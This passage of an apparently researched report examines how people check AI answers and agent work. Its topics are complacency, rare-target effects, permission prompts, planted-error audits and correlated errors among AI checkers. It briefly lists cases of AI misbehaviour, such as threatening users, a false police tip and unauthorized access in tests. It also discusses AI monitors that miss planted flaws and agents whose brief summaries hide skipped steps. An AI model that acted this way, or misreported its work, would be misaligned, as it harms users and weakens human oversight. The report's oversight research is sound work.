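| False police tip | No | No | No | Anthropic |
| AISI's test | No | No | No | AISI's security team |
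| Unauthorized access in Anthropic's security tests | No | No | No | Anthropic, searching its stored records |

Seven cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and like any collection of caught errors, they exclude the errors nobody noticed. The bottom three cases also come from tests, so users had no chance to report the problems first.

Users can recognize some misbehavior without knowing how a model behaved before. Bing's users had no old version to compare, but they knew that a search engine shouldn't threaten them. Comparison matters more for conduct that is acceptable in small amounts, such as praise. When praise increases suddenly, users can compare the model's behavior before and after the change. If a developer made a model slightly more flattering every month, each version would seem normal to people used to the last one, and new users would have nothing to compare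 it with.

Having many users helps expose a fault only if they can tell that they saw the same one. Thousands of people who receive the same odd phrase can recognize it in each other's screenshots. This is harder when the fault takes a different form in each conversation, as it might with a model that flatters each person about something different.

Users also see less of what an agent does as they give it longer tasks. In a chat, the model mostly writes replies, which the user can read. An agent may take hundreds of steps and then summarize them in one paragraph, and the user has to rely on that paragraph unless they open the files, read the log or hear from someone affected.

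## What happens to checking as trust grows

AI systems make fewer mistakes than they did a few years ago, and people who learn this have less reason to check. Whether more errors get past them depends on how quickly checking falls compared with the error rate, and on how much more people use AI.

### A simple model

By the rule given earlier, a check is worth making when the expected loss it prevents, p × d × L, is greater than its cost, k.

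Suppose that a mistake costs $100 (L) and that people who check a wrong answer spot the error half the time (d). A check costs between $0 and $20, spread evenly, depending on how long the answer takes to look up. If people believe, correctly, that 20% of answers are wrong (p), a check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 = $10, so they check the half of the answers that cost less than that to check. They catch 25% of the errors, and the errors they miss make up 15% of all answers.

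If the error rate falls to 2%, a check is worth only $1. People check one answer in twenty and catch 2.5% of the errors, and escaped errors make up 1.95% of answers. With K as the highest cost of a check, the general formulas are:

share of answers checked = p·d·L / K

share of errors caught = p·d²·L / K

catches per answer = p²·d²·L / K

Because p is squared in the last formula, a tenfold fall in errors cuts catches a hundredfold, from 500 to 5 in every 10,000 answers. Escaped errors fall less than eightfold, which is still a large improvement for each user. But if people also ask ten times as many questions, total escaped errors rise from 150 in 1,000 answers to 195 in 10,000, while catches drop from 50 to 5.

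A better AI system can even increase the share of answers with an escaped error, if people are good at recognizing errors when they check:

| Error rate | Answers checked (d = 50%) | Escaped errors, as a share of answers (d = 50%) | Answers checked (d = 90%) | Escaped errors, as a share of answers (d = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 15% | 90% | 3.8% |
| 12% | 30% | 10.2% | 54% | 6.2% |
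| 2% | 5% | 1.95% | 9% | 1.8% |

When d is 90%, cutting the error rate from 20% to 12% lets more errors through, because people skip many checks that were working well. Skipping them is reasonable for these people, since their average cost per answer, counting both mistakes and checking, falls from $11.90 to about $9.10. But a client or patient who receives the answers gets more errors and saves no time.

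The model assumes that people know the true error rate, that every mistake costs the same, and that wrong answers look no different from right ones. It also assumes that people give a better system the same tasks as before. If they instead give it work where a mistake costs $1,000, a check is worth $10 again even at a 2% error rate, so they go back to checking half the answers. Escaped errors then make up 1.5% of answers, but each costs ten times as much, so the average loss from them is $15 per answer, the same as at the start.

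### Complacency and rare errors

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and explained complacency by where people direct their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes their review as showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental strain.

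In a typical experiment, participants do several tasks while an automated system handles another, and they miss many of its rare failures. Researchers have found this repeatedly in both experts and beginners, but mostly in simulators. Because participants were mostly busy with other tasks too, the result probably applies better to a programmer supervising three AI agents than to someone reading a single chatbot answer.

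In the model above, users choose to check less, but those who do check are as good at it as ever. The *rare-target effect* suggests they get worse. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

Many later experiments found the same effect, though its size depends on the task. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that it mostly disappeared when people could take back a hasty answer, but later work found that it persisted when targets were harder to see. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cancer cases into the normal workload of a breast screening clinic, and radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% when half the cases they saw were cancers.

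In signal detection terms, people who rarely see a target mainly raise their threshold for reporting one. This is partly sensible, since the best threshold under the formula for β also rises as errors become rarer. But a higher threshold lowers the recognition rate, d, which in the model affects both whether a check is worthwhile and whether it succeeds. If d fell from 50% to 30% as errors became rarer, then at a 2% error rate people would catch 0.9% of errors instead of 2.5%.

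The rare-target effect should matter most when people read through something, such as a long report or a page of code, looking for a fault. It should matter less when they look up a court case, because the search gives a fairly clear answer however rare fakes have become.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one of these requests with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

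The decline seems to reflect complacency, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been people who approved everything quickly from the start. They were also working in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review was weak.

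About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. Many testers may already have had the habit of clicking "yes", since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so approving them isn't necessarily careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay attention when a decision seems important, although they may reject a plan because of taste rather than an error.

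The experiment didn't vary how often dangerous commands appeared, so it provides little evidence about the rare-target effect. A direct test would give several groups the same wrong answers, mixed with different numbers of right ones.

### Is checking actually declining?

Americans' overall opinion of AI has not improved. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 21% of adults said in March 2026 that they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% in April 2025. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Yet the share who had used AI to research a topic also rose, from 37% to 51%. If the average user asked as many questions and checked the same share of answers as before, unchecked answers would have increased by more than a third.

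General distrust of AI doesn't reliably predict what people do with a particular answer. Someone can worry about AI's effect on society and still accept what a chatbot says about removing a stain. In KFF's *Health Misinformation Tracking Poll*, 54% of adults trusted chatbots at least a fair amount on practical tasks such as cooking, but only 29% did on health. Some of the most distrustful people don't use chatbots at all, so they have no answers to check and catch no errors. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, most non-users gave possible inaccuracy as a reason.

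People who use AI more often trust it more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other, but it asked about trust only once, and people who trust AI may simply be more willing to use it.

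A rough calculation gives some reason to doubt that using AI creates much trust in it. Use grew between April and November 2025. If trust at each level of use had been the same in April as in November, that growth alone would have raised overall trust from about 43% to 50%. The Quinnipiac University Poll found no such rise over a similar period, although it asked a different and more demanding question. Perhaps many of the new users remained skeptical.

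#### Trusting it and knowing that it errs

Some people check AI less as they come to trust it. One respondent told Kelley and colleagues that they had checked AI results at first but had "become more trusting" after using AI for a long time. But people who were very familiar with AI were also more likely to say it often makes mistakes. Their odds of saying so were 2.64 times those of unfamiliar people, after the researchers adjusted for differences in use and attitudes. If 20% of unfamiliar people said this, for example, about 40% of otherwise similar but very familiar people would.

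People who were very familiar with AI also had 2.34 times the odds of finding its results trustworthy. The two findings are consistent if experience teaches people that AI makes mistakes but is still useful. A one-time survey can't show whether such people check more or less than they used to. Kelley and colleagues note that people's inclination to check may change as mistakes become rarer or more subtle, but don't predict in which direction.

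#### What people did over time

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI advice last a single session. It mentions a few exceptions, including a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognized its flaws.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 programmers who, between January and July 2025, each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents had proposed for public software projects. Their average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. About half of the reviewers approved a larger share of changes in the second half, and 28% approved a smaller share. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 28% in the first tenth of their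 reviews to 43% in the last.

Reviewers' comments did not become shorter or less specific. This is some evidence that reviewers weren't growing careless, but a reviewer who approves a change without reading it may leave no comment to measure. The rise in approvals could also be a sensible response to better code, since the agents may have improved over those seven months or people may have learned which jobs to give them. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the approved changes contained more faults.

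Other evidence is mixed:

- In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study with three rounds of data, the share of participants using AI for difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while confidence in verifying the results fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. The paper treats this as a sign of growing overreliance. But confidence isn't checking, and people may have learned how hard verification is.
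- *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) found that 11 of 15 researchers kept having to rebuild their trust by verifying what AI told them. Researchers whose reputations depend on accuracy probably check more than most people.
- Long-time users of Claude are 8.7 percentage points less likely than new ones to simply hand it an instruction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Working through a task with Claude gives people more chances to notice a mistake, but people who stay with a product for months may have differed from the others all along.

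None of this evidence tracks how often the same ordinary chatbot users check answers over time. Anthropic counted fact-checking in Claude conversations during one week of January 2026 and called the result a baseline. Repeating the count would show whether visible checking had changed, as long as the mix of users and tasks stayed similar. There is decent evidence that some people relax as they supervise coding agents, but very little on whether the general public does the same with chatbots.

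### How long an error keeps people alert

Catching an error can interrupt growing complacency. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes in its forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's when they haven't just watched the algorithm fail. Both studies concern whom people choose to rely on, and someone can lose trust in a chatbot without starting to check its answers.

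Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked at whether checking itself revived. They gave 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made an automatic test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden fault but passed the test. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

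Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

When the hidden fault came in the task right after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. This suggests alertness may last for about one task. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the large variation in task difficulty.

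Still, the low figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants caught about the same share of hidden faults whether the visible failure came later in the round (39%) or earlier (40%). That comparison is also weak, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

Feedback on people's own misses may work better. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had turned out. Participants caught 28% of the hidden faults before seeing these results and 51% afterward. Their average confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain the improvement, because the study had no comparison group that went without the results.

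People may also stay careful for longer if they change their routine, because a routine doesn't depend on staying worried. For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses. They gave 18 substantial accounts of missing an error by Claude, and half of those who gave one said it had changed how they work. Some now make Claude quote its source before it gives a recommendation, and others approve each step of a long task separately. But these were motivated volunteers describing their own habits, and dramatic failures are easier to remember than ones that taught them nothing.

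When errors are rarer, people also get fewer reminders to check. In the model, someone catches an error about once every 20 answers when the error rate is 20%, but once every 2,000 answers when it is 2%. Suppose each catch makes the person check the next ten answers, however much effort that takes. They would then check up to half of all answers at the higher error rate, but only about 0.5% at the lower one. People also learn about errors from the news or an angry client, but this may happen long after the bad answer has done its damage.

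### Agents that do more than anyone can read

People may check a smaller share of AI output even if they trust AI no more than before, because there is too much to check. A programmer who can carefully review 500 lines of code a day can review half of what an agent writes if it produces 1,000 lines a day, and a tenth if it produces 5,000. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand.

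Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had given up on reviewing agents' logs and explanations because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and had become less careful with familiar permission requests. They still wanted the records to exist. A full log can help someone investigate afterward, but users won't catch an error with it unless they read it.

Many users turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. However, users lose little by removing a request they would have approved without reading.

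Some of these users may be replacing many small checks with a few better ones. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work for long stretches instead of approving each step, but interrupt it more often. One well-timed interruption can be a better check than 50 automatic approvals. However, people tend to interrupt when they notice something unusual, and they see nothing unusual when an agent silently skips a missing file.

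Long tasks can also mislead people about the chance of an error. If each step has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a task with 100 steps has almost a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake. Someone who has watched hundreds of steps succeed may conclude the agent is nearly perfect and accept a finished task that should be checked carefully.

### Why fewer reports can mean two things

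If reports of errors in a product fall by half, the product may be making half as many errors, or its users may be checking half as often.

In the model, errors and checking fall together, which makes user reports especially misleading. When the error rate drops from 20% to 2%, catches fall by 99%. A developer who assumed that checking had stayed constant would conclude that the error rate had fallen to 0.2%, a tenth of its true value. The number of court decisions about hallucinated citations has recently fallen too. Charlotin credits better models, and he may well be right, but the count would also fall if lawyers and judges looked up fewer cases.

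Companies could tell the explanations apart with other data. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends several ways to check whether human approval of an agent's actions is real or a formality, including measuring how long people take to approve, measuring how often they edit or reject proposals, assessing the quality of a sample of their reviews, and testing whether they notice planted errors. The table below adds a few measures that suit chatbots.

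| Measure | If the AI improves and people check as before | If the AI stays the same and people check less |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Fall | Fall |
| Edits and rejections | Fall | Fall |
| Time spent before approving | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Sources opened per answer | Stay about the same | Fall |
| Errors found in a random audit | Fall | Stay about the same |
| Share of those errors that users had reported | Stays about the same | Falls |

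Approval times are easy to collect, but they can fall because people get faster with practice as well as because they check less. Edits and rejections are no better than reports for measuring how much people check, so the rising approval rate in the study by Yu and colleagues is hard to interpret. The audit is the clearest measure, provided that people who find errors are still as willing to report them.

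Audits also take more work as AI improves. A developer needs about 350 errors in each of two audits to have a good chance of detecting that the share of errors users report has fallen from 12% to 6%. Finding that many errors means examining about 1,750 answers per audit if 20% of answers are wrong, and about 17,500 if 2% are wrong.

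## Ways to support or replace checking by users

A developer can make more checks worthwhile by making them easier to do or by making errors easier to recognize. If users still don't check, another person or AI system can.

### Making a check cheaper

Many chatbots already link to their sources, but people often don't open the links. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were more confident when an AI answer came with sources, so an unopened link can do harm. Chatbots could instead show the relevant passage beside the answer.

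In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this with two other kinds of help. They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group got the full article, another got the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and a third got an AI-written explanation.

| Help given | Seconds per correct judgment | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
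|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. All three pairs give a d′, a measure of how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, of 1.8 to 2.0, so the AI explanations hardly changed this ability. They mainly made people more reluctant to reject any answer, right or wrong.

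This reluctance would matter less if errors were rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, those given paragraphs would catch 40 errors and raise about 150 false alarms, while those given explanations would catch 20 errors and raise about 18 false alarms. The researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. An AI that looked for faults might have helped more.

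Paragraphs can still contain a lot of irrelevant text. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes citing parts of sentences instead. That should work for a date or a place, but less well for a summary of a whole article. When answers were lists or summaries, people with the full article judged them more accurately than people with AI explanations.

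#### Marking what the AI is unsure of

A chatbot could also show which parts of an answer are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Some people saw no measure of uncertainty. Others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or individual words shaded by their uncertainty.

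None of the three displays made people more accurate. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring each step cut the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, perhaps because they relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves. The AI was an old model, and its uncertainty scores may have been poor, since models are often overconfident. Better scores might help, but a display that replaces checking must identify errors correctly.

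#### When does a tool pay?

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) argues that the work of reviewing an AI tool's output, more than its error rate, decides whether the tool is worth using. Ahuja had four models do six kinds of financial paperwork and estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%.

When the AI gave only answers, about 96% were right, but nothing showed which ones to doubt, so Ahuja counted all of them as needing review. When the AI also cited its source and stated its confidence, accuracy was slightly lower (95%), but the reviewer could skip the most confident answers and review only 49% of them. Having the AI also check its own work lowered the share needing review to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as giving only answers. More than 1% of errors remained in 3 of 20 tests with citations and confidence, and in 4 of 20 with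 self-checking.

The 100% figure is closer to an assumption than a measurement. Every model copied fixed fields from documents without error, so a reviewer who knew this could have skipped checking those fields. Most of the documents were also synthetic and tidier than real ones.

Still, simple arithmetic supports the main argument. If doing a task by hand takes m minutes, checking the AI's version takes v, and a person checks a share s of the output, then

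time saved per task = m − s × v

If a task takes ten minutes by hand and checking the AI's output takes two, the tool saves eight minutes even when somebody checks everything. If checking takes nine minutes, the tool saves only one, but checking half the outputs raises the average saving to 5.5 minutes. Improving the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98% saves very little if somebody still has to read every output, because it only reduces the time spent on corrections.

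### Getting people to check

General warnings are the easiest measure to implement, but the evidence that they change behavior is weak and mixed, according to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that people get used to a notice that appears under every answer. They may even take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

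*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) reports an experiment with better results, in which people answered questions with the help of AI output that contained no hallucinations, a low level of them or a high level.

| | No hallucinations | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a warning | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Accuracy with a standard warning | 97% | 81% | 69% |

The small drop in the first column suggests that the warning made a few people doubt correct answers. Participants found the version without warnings easiest to use. Warnings tailored to the output worked better than the standard one, but to write one, a developer must know roughly where the problem is, and could then often fix the answer instead. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) mentions showing warnings only when error rates are particularly high, which would at least keep users from learning to ignore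 them.

#### Asking for the person's own answer first

A *cognitive forcing function* makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which these functions reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. Explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. However, three kinds of forcing function did not reduce the AI's influence in a study where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

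Asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's can also make them stubborn, as in the data that Berger and colleagues combined. It removes much of the benefit of a chatbot too, since someone who can already answer the question may not need one.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that make users think about an AI's plan in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that first drew up a plan. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Combining the prompts gave no further benefit and may have been worse than asking about assumptions alone.

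Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, although it worked less well. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier research in which the most effective prompts were the ones people found frustrating. A company that chooses prompts by asking users what they like could therefore easily pick a less effective one.

### Measuring vigilance with planted errors

Airport X-ray software sometimes adds a fake weapon to the picture of a real bag and tells the screener about it afterward. Because the airport knows how many fakes it planted, it can measure the share that screeners catch.

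Suppose a company plants 100 errors in a chatbot's answers, and users report 12 of them along with 60 real errors. If users notice and report real errors as readily as planted ones, they have reported 12% of the real errors too. The estimated number of real errors is then

60 / 0.12 = 500

Users would have left about 440 of the real errors unreported. The method is capture–recapture, which here uses the company's planted errors as the first list. With only 100 planted errors, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, so there could be between roughly 300 and 860 real errors.

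That range accounts only for chance variation. If users report planted errors twice as readily as real ones, the reporting rate for real errors is 6% and there were 1,000 real errors. This is a serious weakness, because the people who plant errors may not think of the kinds that nobody notices. The planted errors also have to reach the same mix of users as real ones.

Planting errors to test users may itself make them more alert, because they know about the test and because they encounter errors more often. This is useful if the planting continues, but an occasional test will overstate how well they catch errors on ordinary days.

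The ethical limits on planting errors to test users are tighter for a chatbot than for airport screening. Screening software reveals a fake weapon before the bag moves on, so it does no harm, but a wrong drug dose planted in a chatbot's answer could hurt someone who believes it. A company could plant errors for paid testers, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, or for employees who have agreed to it, and correct each error before anyone acts on it. Secretly giving the public false medical or legal answers would be hard to defend, even if the data were very useful.

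*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test for companies whose AI agents do research and write code. The companies would plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, and count how many got past both AI monitors and human reviewers. The paper reports that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so reviewers would almost never see a flaw that the AI monitors had missed, and testing only the reviewers would reveal little.

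### A second AI as the checker

Checkers like RefChecker and the legal citation tools look up a narrow kind of fact in a database. A more general AI checker can read a whole document and compare it with the evidence.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested an *audit agent* on scientific work. The work came from DiscoveryAgent, a system of AI agents that carries out research and records every step. The audit agent is an AI that can search the full record and answer questions about it. The team planted 36 errors in a paper the system had produced, leaving out errors that were very easy or almost impossible to find, and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to look for them. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the audit agent.

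| | Paper and code | With the audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, all four people | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found, per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but eight people is a very small sample. The first group also wasn't allowed to use any AI, so an ordinary chatbot might have given them some of the same benefit. Even with the audit agent, the average person found only about 10% of the planted errors in the hour. Reports that matched no planted error weren't necessarily false alarms, since the paper may have contained other mistakes.

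In a separate test, the audit agent worked alone on lists of 50 claims, half of them altered. Its F1 score was 0.965 when it could search the research record and 0.268 when it had only the report. Most of its performance therefore came from access to the evidence, which a company can provide by keeping good records.

An AI checker can also make people worse at spotting the problems it misses. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games. When the AI missed a real defect, people using it were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for people working alone. People who had both the AI and detailed information about defects were right 35.7% of the time.

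#### When both models make the same mistake

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are independent). Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims.

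| False claims the checker accepts | Correlation (ρ) | Share of the first model's errors it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 58% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 71% |

The two middle values of ρ come from the study, which compared 15 open models. One method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity gave a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, it was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Choosing a more accurate checker can help as much as choosing one from a different family.

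More accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

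Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

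The main panel's ten judges were five small open models, each run with two different prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding the same five models, with one prompt each, to six leading models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But this mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

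Some of the apparent overlap in models' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, models that give the right answer will all seem to make the same error. Ahuja found a case where two models were marked wrong for correct answers. For models that are right more than 90% of the time, a few mistakes in the key could account for a good part of their shared errors.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap in errors when three leading models checked the work of AI agents. On average, they shared 16.1% of their errors on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. But if these figures are percentages of all the errors that either model made, two independent models that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%, so a low overlap can still be several times what chance would produce.

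#### Does a second model find more?

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than from using a different model. A small, cheap model from another company was no better than the original model. Song also couldn't verify some of the records for the original model's reviews.

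This fits earlier research summarized in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). How accurately a model checked an answer depended on how well it could solve the problem itself, and stronger models' errors were much harder to detect. A weak free chatbot is therefore a poor check on a strong model, unless the chatbot can look up the answer.

### Paid audits and rewards

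Experts who check a random sample of answers can find errors that look normal to users. If each answer takes 15 minutes and an expert costs $100 an hour, checking 1,000 answers costs $25,000. A large developer can afford this every week, but a small clinic that has bought an AI tool probably can't.

Random samples contain few answers on any one subject. If 5% of answers are about medicine, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50 medical answers. An auditor who wants to know about medical errors can check 500 medical answers and 500 others, then weight each group by its share of all answers when estimating the overall error rate. Whoever checks the answers must know the subject, and users must have agreed to let somebody read their conversations. An audit also doesn't help people who have already acted on a wrong answer outside the sample.

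Rewards can lead more people to report the errors they recognize, but they also attract bad reports. Suppose a company pays $50 for each confirmed error and spends $10 examining each report. If one report in six is right, each confirmed error costs the company $110. If people use AI to produce reports in bulk and only one in 50 is right, the cost rises to $550. Software security already has this problem. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) warns that plausible reports nobody can verify make human review hard to sustain. Companies can reduce the cost by requiring evidence, such as the conversation and a source that contradicts the AI's answer, though this will discourage some honest users.

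### Who should bear the burden?

Irons and colleagues note that policies in law, research and healthcare increasingly make the person using an AI answer responsible for its accuracy. This is reasonable for a lawyer, who is paid to know the law and can look up the cases, but much less so for a member of the public who asked a chatbot because they didn't know the answer and who may have no reliable source to check its reply against.

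Checking by users can waste a lot of time. If 100,000 people receive the same wrong answer and each spends two minutes checking it, together they spend more than 3,300 hours. The developer might be able to find and fix the fault in a small fraction of that time, and the fix would also protect people who never check.

Competition may not push developers to take on this work. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) found that 61% of users preferred answers with unmarked false statements to answers that marked them, and 69% preferred a confident falsehood to an admission that the AI didn't know. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), showing search results helped people detect hallucinations but lowered their opinion of the system. A developer that helps users find its system's mistakes could therefore lose those users to a competitor that doesn't. This is a good argument for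 legal responsibility of the kind the Air Canada tribunal and the Munich court imposed.

The best argument for relying on users is that only they can see some errors, such as an allergy missing from a patient's record or a misunderstanding of what somebody meant to ask. No amount of spending on audits would reveal all such errors. This is a reason to give users an easy way to report problems and to act on their reports, but it doesn't justify leaving them to find errors that the developer could have found by looking something up. It is fair to expect a patient to notice a missing allergy, but not the wrong dose of a drug they have never taken.
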